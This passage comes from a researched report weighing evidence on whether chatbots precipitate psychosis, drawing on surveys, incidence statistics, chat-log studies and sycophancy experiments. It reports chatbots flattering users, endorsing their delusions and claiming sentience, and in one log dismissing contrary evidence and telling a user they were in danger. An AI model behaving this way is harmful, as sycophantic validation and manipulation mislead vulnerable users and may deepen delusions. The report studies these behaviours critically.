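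| Statement | Low-risk users who agreed | Elevated-risk users who agreed |
|---|---|---|
| AI is basically an attempt by powerful people to control the world | 14.7% | 30.7% |
| AI systems use people's data to influence world events | 10.6% | 27.0% |
| AI can reveal that I am a special or powerful person | 8.8% | 28.2% |
| AI helps me understand secret messages meant only for me | 6.9% | 24.1% |
| Someone is using AI to monitor me in particular | 4.6% | 13.7% |
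| I have discovered hidden truths about the world through AI | 3.6% | 17.8% |
| AI gives me facts about how others are working to harm me | 3.1% | 17.0% |
| Others are using AI to harm me | 2.8% | 13.7% |

The low-risk column is more relevant to people with no psychiatric history, and its figures are higher than one might expect. The low-risk group was larger, so it included 42 of the 100 people who said AI helped them understand secret messages.

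Few of those 42 are likely to have had a delusion. People can agree with a statement without holding a fixed false belief, and some of the statements can be interpreted in ordinary ways. A person might agree that AI systems influence world events after reading about election campaigns. Careless answers probably contributed too. 4.4% of participants failed the attention checks. If another 3% had answered at random but passed, they alone would have produced about 1.2% agreement with every statement, since two of the five possible answers counted as agreement. That would be more than a third of the low-risk figure for the rarest beliefs.

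Part of the association between these statements and the symptom score also arises because the two measures cover similar experiences. Someone who feels watched will tend to say so whether a question is about people in general or about AI. The correlation was 0.40 across all users but only 0.11 within the low-risk group.

### Why one survey cannot show which came first

Participants were surveyed only once, so the results can't distinguish an effect of chatbots from reverse causation or from a confounder such as loneliness. Grouping people by their current symptoms makes such an effect especially hard to see.

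If a chatbot had made a healthy woman suspicious of her neighbours in May, the survey would have placed her in the elevated-risk group in July, where she would look like a vulnerable person who happened to use chatbots a lot. The groups also don't correspond to psychiatric history, since a person who had recovered from an earlier episode could score below 20 and a person who had never seen a psychiatrist could score above it.

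A longitudinal survey, which questions the same people repeatedly, could follow chatbot users who start with no symptoms and show whether heavy users develop more symptoms than light users. Nobody seems to have published one. *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots*, published in August 2026, found only seven articles on AI psychosis. Six were conceptual, and the seventh tested chatbots' replies.

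### OpenAI's 0.07%

The largest count of possible symptoms comes from ChatGPT conversations. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025) estimated that about 0.07% of ChatGPT's weekly users and about 0.01% of messages show possible signs of a mental health emergency related to psychosis or mania. To get these figures, the company wrote detailed guides to what worrying conversations look like, had outside clinicians review the guides, and used automatic classifiers to look for the signs in real conversations.

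ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users at the time. Gizmodo's *OpenAI data shows hundreds of thousands of users display signs of mental health challenges* calculated that 0.07% of them was about 560,000 people, and that 0.01% of the 18 billion messages sent each week was 1.8 million. OpenAI's *Introducing MentalHealthBench* (2026) reports that more than a billion people now use ChatGPT each week, so the same share would be at least 700,000 people. But the share may have changed. OpenAI does not appear to have published a newer estimate, and it warned in 2025 that later measurements might not be comparable because its methods were still developing.

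Even if the 0.07% is accurate, it measures how many users write something worrying in a given week, which is very different from how many fall ill. A man who has had schizophrenia for 20 years and writes about his voices every week adds to the figure every week. People like him could account for all of it. In many countries, around 1% of people develop a psychotic disorder at some point in their lives. If that is true of ChatGPT's users, about 10 million of them have had or will have one. If 7% of those 10 million wrote something worrying in a given week, that would be 700,000 people, the full 0.07%.

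Some of the others are probably not ill. OpenAI says it had to accept false alarms to find a useful share of the real cases, and that when a condition is very rare, even an accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones. Such a test could flag a novelist drafting a paranoid character's diary or a daughter describing her father's delusions. The estimate must also miss people who have delusions but don't reveal them in their messages to ChatGPT.

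The two percentages together suggest that most of the people counted were not in a delusional spiral. If 560,000 people sent 1.8 million worrying messages in the week, they averaged about three each, whereas the Danish student or Allan Brooks would have sent hundreds. A small group could still have written about their delusions all day, but only if nearly everyone else sent a single worrying message.

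An overall percentage for one week doesn't show whether worrying messages become more common in the weeks after a person's use rises sharply, or which tends to come first, the rise or the first worrying message. OpenAI could check both using the same data.

### The number expected by chance

To estimate how many users would become psychotic if chatbots had no effect, we need the incidence of psychotic disorders, the rate at which new cases appear. *International incidence of psychotic disorders, 2002–17* (Jongsma, Turner and colleagues, 2019) reviewed 177 papers and combined the 44 estimates that covered all psychotic disorders. The result was 26.6 new cases a year per 100,000 people, with a margin of error from 22.0 to 31.7.

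The calculation is then simple:

1,000,000,000 users × 26.6 ÷ 100,000 = 266,000 first episodes a year

With the margin of error, the estimate ranges from 220,000 to 317,000. It comes to about 730 people a day, all of whom would have used ChatGPT around the time they fell ill. Applying the general rate to users seems reasonable, since Buck and Maheux found that people who had used chatbots had no more symptoms than people who had not.

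But the right rate depends heavily on who the users are and where they live.

| Rate used | New cases per 100,000 a year | First episodes a year among a billion users |
|---|---|---|
| All estimates combined | 26.6 | 266,000 |
| Lowest local estimate (Santiago, Spain) | 6.3 | 63,000 |
| Highest local estimate (United States) | 90.0 | 900,000 |
| Ages 18 to 24 only | 44.2 | 442,000 |
| Ages 60 to 64 only | 5.5 | 55,000 |

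The age figures come from *Treated Incidence of Psychotic Disorders in the Multinational EU-GEI Study*, a study of 2,774 first episodes in 17 areas of six countries. Young adults fall ill at eight times the rate of people in their early sixties. They are also the heaviest users of chatbots, according to *Generative Artificial Intelligence Use and Adolescent Mental Health*, so the true number is probably higher than 266,000.

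Differences between countries are harder to interpret because some of them come from how researchers count cases. National registers record every contact with the health system, and Jongsma and colleagues found that they gave a rate of schizophrenia about two and a half times as high as studies that counted only people arriving at a particular service. The American figure of 90 comes from a very large study that also counted inclusively. Rates still differ by place when methods are comparable, as they were in the six-country study that found Santiago's very low rate. We know least about some of the countries where chatbot use is growing. Of the 177 papers, 140 were about Europe, and only two covered any part of Africa.

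Most of these 266,000 people would not have been using a chatbot for hours a day. Suppose, as a guess, that one user in a hundred does so for several weeks or more in a given year. If heavy use had no effect, about 2,660 heavy users would still have a first episode that year. That is far more than all the cases that doctors, journalists and lawyers have described.

Masley (2025) made an early argument of this kind in *Stories of AI turning users delusional don't make sense*. But it can't show that chatbots have no effect, because we would see just as many striking cases if chatbots had caused one in ten of them. If coincidence explained all the cases, they should resemble ordinary first episodes, many of which involve hallucinated voices. Au Yeung and colleagues found that hallucinations were rare in the reported cases. This is only slight evidence against coincidence, since journalists may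 prefer to write about people with grand theories than about people who hear voices.

The expected 266,000 first episodes a year come to about 5,100 a week. OpenAI's estimate that 0.07% of users show possible signs of psychosis or mania in any week comes to 700,000 of a billion users, more than 130 times as many.

### A survey about friends and colleagues

The best-known informal estimate comes from the psychiatrist Scott Alexander, who surveyed readers of his blog, Astral Codex Ten, in 2025 and described the survey in *In Search Of AI Psychosis*. He didn't tell readers the topic beforehand, so that people with a story to tell would not be more likely to answer. He asked whether they or any of their family, co-workers or 100 closest friends had shown signs of AI psychosis.

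Of the 4,156 people who replied, 1.7% said yes, and they reported 77 cases. Alexander assumed that each person had about 150 people close to them, for a total of 623,400 people, which gives about one case per 8,000. Since chatbots had been popular for about a year, he treated this as a yearly rate and rounded it to 1 in 10,000. To check the method, he asked the same readers how many people close to them were called Michael or had an identical twin. Their answers gave rates of 1.2% for Michaels and 0.3% for twins, close to the true rates of 1.3% and 0.4%.

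His readers described 60 cases clearly enough for him to classify as some form of AI psychosis.

| What the reader described | Cases |
|---|---|
| A psychotic illness before the chatbot | 19 |
| No earlier psychosis, but a major risk factor such as drug use or an obsession with conspiracy theories | 19 |
| No known risk factor, and odd new beliefs without clear psychosis | 16 |
| No known risk factor, and clear psychosis | 6 |

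Only the last six cases are relevant to whether chatbots can make healthy people psychotic. They were a tenth of the total, so Alexander estimated the rate of such cases at 1 in 100,000 people a year.

Alexander presents this rate only as a rough order of magnitude, and six cases can't support more. By chance alone, the same method could easily have produced a rate a third as high or twice as high. His checks are clever, but they test whether people can count their friends using something they all know, such as whether a friend is called Michael. Fewer people know that a colleague was in hospital, or why. Alexander also counted a risk factor as absent when the reader didn't mention one, but a reader is unlikely to know whether a co-worker's aunt had schizophrenia.

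The survey doesn't include the number expected by chance either, but we can estimate it. At the pooled rate, about 166 of the 623,400 people would have had a first episode of psychosis that year in any case. If 4% of those 166 had been talking to a chatbot enough for a friend to notice, they would account for all six cases. The survey's estimate is therefore better understood as the rate at which healthy people become psychotic and a friend connects it with a chatbot, whether or not the chatbot caused the episode.

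### How large an effect could go unnoticed

If Alexander's stricter figure is right and chatbots caused every one of those cases, that would be one extra case per 100,000 users a year, or 10,000 people a year across a billion users. But it would raise the incidence of psychosis only from 26.6 to 27.6 per 100,000, an increase of about 4%.

Ordinary health statistics could easily miss a rise of that size. At the pooled rate, the 1.4 million people of the Central Denmark Region would have about 370 first episodes a year. If everyone there used chatbots, the effect would add 14 episodes, while chance typically moves the yearly total up or down by about 19. Reliably detecting a 4% rise from one year to the next would require a register covering more than 40 million people, with nothing else changing between the two years.

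Such a small overall rise could still mean a large increase in risk for some people. If all 10,000 extra cases occurred among 10 million heavy users, that group would have 100 extra cases per 100,000 people a year. Their risk would be nearly five times normal, about what Di Forti and colleagues found for daily use of high-potency cannabis. A study comparing heavy users with other people would easily detect this increase, even though it would be hard to see in national statistics.

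First episodes are rare, which makes them hard to study. At the rate for ages 18 to 24, a group of 1,000 heavy users would have about one first episode every two years. To detect even a doubling of the risk, a one-year study would need more than 50,000 heavy users and as many people who used chatbots little or not at all. A smaller longitudinal survey could track milder symptoms, but most people with mild symptoms never become psychotic. Researchers would need far fewer people if they started with patients in a first episode and asked about their past, as the cannabis researchers did.

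### First episodes since chatbots arrived

There seems to be no published study of the incidence of first episodes of psychosis in 2024 or later. The latest large study of incidence ends in 2023, the first full year after ChatGPT's launch, when few people used chatbots as heavily as the people in the case reports later did.

That study, by Daniel Myran and colleagues, covers 12.2 million people in Ontario, Canada. HealthDay's *Incidence of psychotic disorders higher in more recent birth cohorts* (2026) reports that the yearly incidence of psychotic disorders rose by 60% between 1997 and 2023 among people aged 14 to 20, but stayed level or fell among those aged 21 to 50. Among people born in 2000 to 2004, 0.55% had a diagnosis by age 20, twice the share among people born 25 years earlier, according to 2 Minute Medicine's *The incidence of psychotic disorders has increased in more recent birth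 cohorts* (2026).

Nearly all of this rise came before chatbots, so they can't have caused it. In Scimex's *Psychosis rates may be climbing among younger generations* (2026), Myran says that the cause is unknown and that drug use, including cannabis, is a leading possibility. Doctors may also have become quicker to assess and diagnose young people.

The trend would make any effect of chatbots on teenagers hard to recognise. A 60% rise over 26 years is about 1.8% a year, so an extra 4% would look like two more years of the same trend. Rates can also fall quickly. *Temporal trends of psychiatric disorders incidence by sex, education and immigration status* covers five million Swedes aged 25 to 61 between 2004 and 2019. It found that most psychiatric disorders other than autism and attention deficit disorders were stable or becoming less common, in one case by 5.7% a year. A fall that large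 would more than offset 10,000 extra cases worldwide.

Adults over 20 would be a better group to watch, at least in Ontario, because their rate had not been rising. Several of the best-known people in the press accounts were also well past the usual age for a first episode. Few people that age become psychotic by chance, so any extra cases would stand out more.

Figures for 2024 and 2025 would be especially useful because they might distinguish the two meanings of "precipitant". If chatbots cause episodes that would never otherwise have happened, incidence should rise as heavy use spreads and then stay high. If they only bring episodes forward by some months, incidence should rise at first and then return to its old level, because some people who would have fallen ill later would already have done so. A researcher who began counting in 2027 could miss that temporary rise.

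## Chat logs of people who became deluded

Unlike surveys and hospital notes, chat logs record the words a user and a chatbot exchanged, in order and often over months. In principle, researchers could use them to tell whether a strange idea came from the user or the chatbot, and whether it appeared before or after heavy use began. But few people want to share such private conversations, so the main published studies use logs from the same 19 users, many of them from one support group.

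### The Human Line Project

The group is the Human Line Project, a Canadian non-profit for people who say a chatbot harmed them. Allan Brooks, the father who had asked ChatGPT about pi, helped found its peer support group. Michigan Public (2026) reported that it had around 200 members in January. CBS News later reported more than 300 people across this group and another for friends and relatives.

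*Delusions and Harms Associated With AI Chatbot Use* (Morrin, Soundararajan et al., 2026) analysed 185 reports that people sent through the project's website between August 2025 and February 2026. Users wrote 95 of them, and relatives, partners, friends and others wrote the rest. The median age of the affected users was 35, which is older than usual for a first episode of psychosis. Two clinicians read each report, and 102 reports clearly described delusions. In 50 of those, the chatbot had validated the user's beliefs.

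The clinicians suspected a new mental illness in 83 reports (44.9%) and a worsening of an existing one in only 21. These counts are weak evidence that most of these people had been well, because the reports contain little reliable information about their past. Among users who wrote about themselves, 52 of 95 (54.7%) mentioned an earlier psychiatric diagnosis, and eight mentioned a psychotic disorder. Only eight of the 90 reports from other people mentioned any diagnosis, but the form they filled in had no question about it. The overall rate of earlier diagnoses, 32.4%, is therefore almost certainly too low.

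The published percentages also imply that the clinicians suspected a new illness in about 59% of the reports from relatives and others, compared with 32% of users' own reports. They were therefore most likely to suspect a new illness when they knew least about the person's history. They often disagreed about whether an illness was new, with a kappa of only 0.35 (0 means agreement no better than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement).

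Most of the 86 people whose reports included a date said the harm began between April and September 2025. That April, OpenAI released its most flattering version of GPT-4o, and ChatGPT began to draw on users' earlier conversations. Morrin and colleagues note the coincidence but say growing chatbot use could also explain the dates. Another likely reason is that the project's form opened in August 2025, when harm from that spring and summer was fresh in people's minds.

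### Nineteen logs

For *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026) collected complete conversations instead of recollections. They advertised for volunteers who felt that a chatbot had harmed them, received other logs through the Human Line Project, and followed up with some people referred by journalists. They excluded logs that were not in English, were in hard-to-read formats, or showed no sign of delusions. The 19 people whose logs remained had exchanged 391,562 messages with chatbots, mostly GPT-4o where the model was known. The logs ranged from 125 to 121,415 messages.

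After reading samples of the chat logs, the researchers drew up 28 codes, or labels for things a user or chatbot might do in a message. The codes cover flattery, affection, delusional content, mental health and harm. There were too many messages to label by hand, so the researchers used Google's Gemini 3 Flash to score how well each code fitted each message, with the three preceding messages as context.

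They then checked 560 of these decisions against the majority view of three human raters. Gemini's decisions matched the majority view 77.9% of the time, with a kappa of 0.57, close to the 0.61 among the raters themselves. Gemini applied a code wrongly 116 times and missed one only eight times, so many of the percentages in the study are probably too high. The table compares six codes with the results of the check.

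| What the message does | Share of messages | Gemini's labels that raters confirmed |
|---|---|---|
| User endorses a delusion | 15.5% of user messages | 8 of 12 |
| Chatbot endorses a delusion | 29.4% of chatbot messages | 9 of 12 |
| Chatbot claims or implies that it is sentient | 21.2% of chatbot messages | 13 of 14 |
| Chatbot affirms or encourages the user | 65.0% of chatbot messages | 15 of 18 |
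| Chatbot gives the user or their ideas grand significance | 37.5% of chatbot messages | 4 of 13 |
| Chatbot restates what the user said | 36.3% of chatbot messages | 3 of 9 |

The claims of sentience are among the more reliable results. The best-known figure, that more than 80% of chatbot messages contained a marker of flattery, is less reliable. Moore and colleagues give it as more than 70% elsewhere in the same paper, and it depends partly on the two codes at the bottom of the table. Chatbots also ordinarily restate what users say. Without logs from people who stayed well, we can't tell whether these users received more flattery than anyone else.

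After a message in which either party expressed romantic interest, the conversation continued, on average, for more than twice as long as it did after other messages at a similar point. In the three messages after a user expressed such interest, the chatbot was 7.4 times as likely as usual to express it too, and 3.9 times as likely to claim or imply that it was sentient. Romantic exchanges could be one reason people stay up late talking to chatbots. But people may also become affectionate because they are already in a long conversation, and the researchers accept that the link could run in either direction.

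In one log, a user and a chatbot built a belief from each other's words. The user, who often engaged in sexual role-play with the chatbot, asked it for a ritual message that would preserve its personality despite the company's safeguards. The chatbot wrote one about a persona who was "mythic, poetic, sensuous, holy, and untamed". The user pasted the message into one conversation after another and kept revising it. The chatbot then said the message had caused "emergent behavior" and told the user, "You built a symbolic consciousness scaffolding."

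The user started the role-play and made the request, and the chatbot supplied the wording and claimed that the ritual had worked. Each separate conversation contained the text that told the chatbot how to behave, but to the user it may have looked as if the same being kept returning, which would be strong evidence that it was real. Six of the 19 logs involved some kind of ritual.

### A model of who influences whom

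Dohnány and colleagues had proposed that users and chatbots make each other more delusional, and Chandra and colleagues had built a similar loop into their mathematical model. Neither group had tested the idea on real conversations. *The Dynamics of Delusion* (Mehta, Moore and colleagues, 2026) tested it on the 19 logs, using only Gemini's labels of whether each message endorsed a delusion. Gemini labeled 15.3% of user messages and 28.6% of chatbot messages as endorsing one.

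Their model has four paths of influence: from the user to the chatbot, from the chatbot to the user, and from each to their own later messages.

1. Each delusional message adds one unit of influence to two paths, one leading to the other party and one leading back to the sender.
2. The influence on each path fades by a fixed proportion every time the party at the receiving end writes a message. If new delusional messages arrive before the old influence has gone, it builds up.
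3. The model multiplies the influence left on each path by that path's strength. It then adds the results to a baseline to predict how likely the next message is to be delusional.

For the user's next message, the sum is:

log-odds of a delusional message = user's baseline + (strength of chatbot's influence × amount left) + (strength of user's own influence × amount left)

Adding to the log-odds (the logarithm of the odds) multiplies the odds. The researchers let the baselines and strengths vary from person to person and estimated the average of each. They report how fast influence fades as a half-life, the number of turns it takes for it to fall by half.

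| Path | Strength | Half-life (turns) | Average influence during the conversations (log-odds) |
|---|---|---|---|
| User on chatbot | 5.68 | 0.46 | 0.24 |
| Chatbot on user | 1.25 | 0.81 | 0.38 |
| Chatbot on itself | 1.25 | 2.52 | 1.09 |
| User on themselves | 1.01 | 2.40 | 0.39 |

The strength of 5.68 looks enormous, but most of it has faded by the time the chatbot replies. With the average baseline and no recent delusional messages, a chatbot's reply has about a 7% chance of being delusional. If the user writes one delusional message, the chance for the next reply rises to about 21%, and for the reply after that it is back to about 9%. In the other direction, one delusional message from the chatbot raises the chance that the user's next message is delusional from about 5% to 8%, and then it falls to 6%. (These figures leave out the effect of each party's own earlier messages.)

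As Mehta and colleagues report, the chatbot's influence on the user lasted longer than the user's influence on the chatbot, but only by a message or two. A single delusional message from the user had a larger total effect than one from the chatbot. The chatbot's influence was larger on average mainly because it made delusional statements almost twice as often.

The strongest influence was the chatbot's influence on itself. Once a chatbot had endorsed a delusion, it tended to go on doing so. If the researchers are right, starting a new conversation might do more good than one sceptical reply. But their model can't test this, because it assumes that all influence disappears when a conversation ends. That assumption is wrong for the user with the ritual message, who carried the chatbot's words from one conversation to the next.

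To test whether the chatbot influences the user at all, the researchers removed that influence from their model and fitted it again. In the reduced model, only users' own earlier messages can make them more likely to write something delusional, and the chatbot just echoes them. This model fitted the data much worse (the test statistic was about 2,988, where about 8 would have been significant). But with so many messages, even a weak influence would easily be statistically significant, so the size of the estimates is more informative than their significance.

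### Why the model does not settle the cause

The test shows that the chatbot's messages help predict what the user will write next, even after controlling for the user's earlier messages. Statisticians call this Granger causality, but it doesn't prove that the chatbot's messages cause the user's, just as a falling barometer helps predict a storm but doesn't cause it.

Rising mania could produce the same pattern. Suppose a man becomes manic over an evening. His messages grow wilder, the chatbot mirrors them, and his next messages are wilder still because his mood is still rising. Each chatbot reply would come before another increase in his delusional statements, even if he would have become just as ill writing in a notebook. The model includes his earlier messages, but only as delusional or not, which is a crude measure of his mood.

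Labelling errors could also create an apparent influence. When checked against human raters, Gemini missed about a fifth of the delusional user messages. If it misses one but labels the chatbot's agreement as delusional, the chatbot will seem to have introduced a delusion that the user had already expressed. Gemini also used the three preceding messages to label each one, so a delusional reply from the chatbot may have made it more likely to label the user's next message as delusional. Purely random errors, however, would tend to hide a real influence, so it is hard to say how far off the estimate is, or in which direction.

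The lack of a comparison group is probably the most serious problem. All 19 people had a bad outcome, and the researchers had discarded logs without delusions. Novelists and players of fantasy games may have similar loops with chatbots without coming to harm. Researchers could fit the model to the logs of people who discussed consciousness or new physics with a chatbot for months and stayed well. If the loops were just as strong, something else would have to explain why the 19 became deluded.

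Mehta and colleagues acknowledge that evidence from timing can't replace an experiment, and that deliberately provoking long delusional episodes would be unethical. Changes to ChatGPT might partly substitute for one. OpenAI released and withdrew the flattering April 2025 update on dates unrelated to any one user's mood. If users' delusional messages rose and fell with the update across thousands of logs, individual episodes of mania could not easily explain the pattern. Nineteen logs are too few for this test, and Moore and colleagues did not have enough data even to say whether GPT-4o and GPT-5 differed.

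The model makes it less likely that chatbots merely repeated what these users already believed. That is some support for the chatbot as an amplifier, but much weaker support for it as a catalyst, because the model describes how delusional statements rise and fall within conversations and doesn't explain how a healthy person came to make them.

### How the delusions began

Neither paper counts how often the user, rather than the chatbot, made the first delusional statement. Moore and colleagues' short summaries of the logs contain evidence for either answer. One user came to believe that they had invented a way to see into the future, after the chatbot gave a mistaken explanation of some physics. Another asked for mind-blowing insights about reality, and the chatbot invented "Stillness Wave Theory", which the two then developed together. In a third log, the user showed the chatbot articles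 and comments from friends that contradicted its claims about sentience. The chatbot dismissed them and persuaded the user that they were in danger because they had discovered something others wanted to suppress.

In other logs, the user seems to have raised the delusional ideas first. One wrote about the drug DMT, psychiatric misdiagnoses and discoveries in mathematics, then tried to found a church. Another asked the chatbot to disregard reality. Sometimes there may be no single message that marks the start of the delusion. One user spent a long time writing a screenplay with the chatbot and had it play a recurring character. At some point the user began to take the fiction as real, and fell in love after the chatbot produced love letters.

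A count from the existing labels would not be very reliable. About a third of the user messages that Gemini labelled as delusional in the check were mislabelled, so the first such label in a log could easily be wrong. People would have to read the early conversations closely, preferably without knowing what happened later.

The logs also don't yet show how long people used the chatbot normally before their delusions began. The eleven logs with dates each span between 346 and 1,006 days, but that includes everything up to the last saved message, and the researchers don't say when the first delusional message appeared. In the Human Line Project's reports, the median length of chatbot use was 12 months and the median length of symptoms was four months, which suggests that many people had used a chatbot for months before symptoms began. But the two medians come from different subsets of the reports,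 and a year of use could include only a few weeks of heavy use.

Interviews with users give a better idea of the order of events, though they depend on memory. Yang, Schoenwald and colleagues (2026) interviewed nine people for *AI-Induced Delusional Spirals*, and the group had interviewed many of the people who shared their logs. Participants often began with practical tasks such as work or creative projects, then drifted towards emotional support, role-play or grand theories. Morrin's group had found a similar progression in press reports. Several participants came to regard the chatbot as sentient. Some lost sleep or money or strained their relationships, and some contacted outsiders or tried to patent their ideas.

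*Understanding Lived Experiences During Maladaptive Human-Chatbot Interactions*, a poster on the same study, quotes participants on what drew them in. One said the chatbot appealed to a longing for "discovery and visibility and validation", and another mentioned a "midlife crisis". These remarks suggest that some people were already unhappy or unfulfilled, which is common and far from a psychiatric illness. One participant later said, "I was just wrong." Someone who had recovered from psychosis could say that, but so could someone who had made an embarrassing mistake, so the interviews can't show how many participants had been psychotic. The researchers had interviewed 15 people by April 2026 and were still recruiting.

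For this report's question, the biggest gap in the logs is the users' psychiatric history. Moore and colleagues had no official diagnoses, and only four of the 19 users gave even their age and gender. In 15 of the 19 logs, Gemini labeled at least five messages as saying that the user had, or believed they had, a mental disorder. Raters confirmed only six of the ten such labels they checked, and these labels cover self-diagnosis, conditions unrelated to psychosis, and statements made after the delusions began. Even so, it would be unwise to assume that most of these users had no psychiatric history. The logs have since been used in tests of chatbots, such as *DelusionEval* (2026), where the missing histories matter less.

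The study of patients' conversations by Sarma's group in San Francisco could fill that gap, because it will draw on psychiatric histories and treatment records. López González reports in *Psychiatrists hope chat logs can reveal the secrets of AI psychosis* that the group is working with Stanford University and also hopes to find patterns in the logs that could predict a crisis. The researchers planned to begin in 2026 and do not appear to have published any results by December. The records should let them separate patients who had never been ill from those who had, which nobody can do reliably with the 19 logs. But the study will not include people who became deluded and never saw a psychiatrist, as may be true of some in the Human Line Project.

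## Experiments on volunteers and tests of chatbots

The most direct way to test whether chatbots can precipitate psychosis would be to recruit many thousands of healthy people, have half of them talk for months to a chatbot built to encourage delusions, and count the first psychotic episodes in each half. No ethics committee would approve this. Researchers may still keep volunteers awake for a night or two, because sleep usually cures the resulting symptoms, but volunteers who became deluded after using a chatbot might not recover.

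Researchers have therefore studied the two sides of the conversation separately. Some have had volunteers talk to a flattering chatbot about harmless subjects and measured how sure of themselves the volunteers became. Others have sent chatbots the kind of message a deluded person might write and rated the replies. For a chatbot to feed delusions as Dohnány and colleagues proposed, it would have to endorse strange beliefs, and its endorsement would have to make people surer of them. Experiments can test each condition, but not whether a person who has become surer will go on to develop psychosis.

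### A number puzzle

Batista and Griffiths (2026), in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, gave 557 people a version of a puzzle that dates from 1960. Everyone saw the numbers 2-4-6 and had to guess the rule. The rule was only that all three numbers were even, though a natural guess is that each number is two more than the last. In each of three rounds, participants saw three numbers, stated their guess and rated from 0 to 100 how likely it was to be right. A chatbot running OpenAI's GPT-5.1 supplied the new numbers. The median participant finished in 5.4 minutes.

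Each participant used one of five versions of the chatbot. One version gave examples that fitted the participant's guess, such as 8-10-12, and another gave examples that broke it, such as 2-8-14. A third gave random examples from a fixed list of even numbers, regardless of the guess. The default version had no instructions about which examples to choose. The fifth had instructions to praise the participant's thinking, and 11.8% of its users found the rule. The table shows the results for the other four.

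| How the chatbot chose examples | Found the rule | Average change in confidence |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 29.5% | −56.8 points |
| To contradict the guess | 14.1% | −20.6 points |
| To fit the guess | 8.4% | +9.5 points |
| Default, no instructions | 5.9% | +5.4 points |

Batista and Griffiths had planned most of their comparisons in advance, and not all of them gave clear results. People who saw fitting examples found the rule less often than people who saw contradicting ones, but chance could easily explain the difference (p = 0.143). The default chatbot did significantly worse than the contradicting one only on a one-sided test, which looks for a difference only in the predicted direction (p = 0.043). As predicted, the default chatbot and the one that fitted its examples to the guess did not differ significantly in discovery or confidence. The gap between 5.9% and 29.5% comes from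 an exploratory comparison, though it is far too large to be due to chance.

The default chatbot raised people's confidence by only about five points, while seeing random examples lowered it by 57 points, because many of those examples could not fit people's guesses. The 57-point figure may be somewhat off, since 16.1% of that group never gave a final rating. The default chatbot seems to have done harm mainly by leaving out evidence that would have made people doubt themselves.

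The researchers explain this with a model close to that of Chandra and colleagues, in which users treat examples chosen to fit their guess as if they were independent evidence. Each user becomes more confident, but across a large group who start with different guesses, average belief in each rule doesn't change, so the group gets no closer to the truth.

This is still far from delusion. The guesses were reasonable, and the participants had nothing at stake in them. The people who saw random examples also readily gave up their guesses when the evidence contradicted them, which a deluded person would not do.

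### Opinions and quarrels

Two other sets of experiments used topics people care about more. According to Batista and Griffiths, Rathje and colleagues found that brief conversations with a sycophantic chatbot made people's attitudes more extreme and more certain. Participants also rated themselves as more intelligent, more empathetic and better than average afterward. Cheng and colleagues studied personal conflicts and found that people who had talked to a sycophantic chatbot were more convinced they were in the right and less willing to make up with the other person.

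Participants in both studies liked the chatbot that misled them. Rathje's participants rated its answers as better, and Cheng's participants trusted it more and thought it was less biased. This could matter for people who become deluded, because users who think a chatbot is unbiased have little reason to discount its agreement.

Together with the number puzzle, these experiments are good evidence that ordinary people can become surer of a wrong or one-sided view after a few minutes with an agreeable chatbot. It is less clear that the effect builds up.

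### Trials lasting weeks

The longest test of sycophancy itself is one of five studies in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026). It lasted three weeks and included 1,364 Americans. A control group used no chatbot, while the other participants discussed personal matters with one every other day. The researchers randomly assigned the chatbot users to a sycophantic chatbot, a neutral one that presented several perspectives, or a challenging one that argued back.

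Over three weeks, participants with the sycophantic chatbot were no more certain of their views than those with the neutral one, and their certainty stayed flat or fell slightly. If flattery steadily increased certainty, at least the beginning of a rise should have been visible in that time. These participants were also no less humble about what they knew, and they did not rate themselves more highly against the average person. An additional study of 1,099 people did not find that a single conversation about a conflict made them blame the other person more or consider that person's perspective less.

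These results don't fit well with those of Rathje and Cheng. The choice of comparison may explain part of the difference, since people with the sycophantic chatbot *were* more certain than people whose chatbot challenged them. As in the number puzzle, agreement may matter mostly because people don't hear the objections that would have made them less sure. If so, a friend who objects could provide much of the protection, and people who have stopped seeing their friends would be at greater risk.

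The trial did find a small effect on satisfaction with real-world social contact, which participants with the sycophantic chatbot rated at 5.51 out of 7, compared with 5.70 for those with the neutral chatbot. Participants with the sycophantic chatbot felt more understood by it as the weeks went on, and by the end were nearly as inclined to ask it for personal advice as to ask friends and family. Yet they spent just as much time with other people, which is weak evidence against the idea that flattery alone leads people to withdraw, at least within three weeks.

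The conditions were also much milder than in the reported cases. The chatbot kept no memory of earlier conversations, so it could not build a shared story as ChatGPT did with the Danish student. Participants talked to it on a schedule, not all night. In a separate study, however, Ibrahim and colleagues let 500 people try all three kinds of chatbot without labels, and 54.6% chose to continue with the sycophantic one. Many people will therefore choose a flattering chatbot if companies offer one.

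*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (2025) reports a four-week randomised trial by OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. The 981 participants exchanged more than 300,000 messages with a chatbot, about 11 a day each. The researchers' measures included loneliness, emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic use, but not psychosis. Few participants can have used the chatbot nearly as heavily as Allan Brooks, who talked to ChatGPT for more than 300 hours.

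Neither trial could have detected an effect on first episodes of psychosis. The expected number by chance was about 0.02 in each trial, so even ten times the risk would probably have produced none.

### Measuring delusion-like thinking

Trials of this size could detect changes in milder symptoms. Researchers could add a questionnaire like the one Buck and Maheux used, which takes a few minutes, and compare the groups' scores before and after. Nobody seems to have published such a trial.

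The nearest existing measure is a score for delusion-related language. *AI Psychosis* (2026) tracks this score through a conversation and reports that it rose much less when the chatbot's replies took the user's current score into account. This suggests that changing the replies can change the course of a conversation. But someone writing fiction could score highly without being deluded, and a deluded person who hid their beliefs could score low.

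Researchers could also test whether making a chatbot less agreeable reduces delusion-like beliefs, rather than trying to induce them. They could recruit people who already use a chatbot for hours a day, give half of them a less agreeable version, and compare the two groups' beliefs some months later. No one would face a risk they had not already chosen. If the beliefs faded more in the group with the less agreeable chatbot, that would be evidence that flattery had been sustaining them, though not that it had started them.

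### Replies to a single psychotic message

Tests of chatbots can measure how much validation users are likely to receive. If chatbots rarely endorsed delusions, theories in which their agreement causes the harm would fail.

For *Evaluation of large language model chatbot responses to psychotic prompts* (*JAMA Psychiatry*, March 2026), Elaine Shen and colleagues wrote 79 messages that a person with psychosis might send. The messages covered unusual beliefs, suspicion, grandiosity, hallucinations and disorganised speech. The researchers paired each with a control message of similar length and structure but without the psychotic content. In late August 2025 they sent all 158 messages to three versions of ChatGPT. Clinicians who did not know which version had replied rated each answer as completely appropriate, somewhat appropriate or completely inappropriate.

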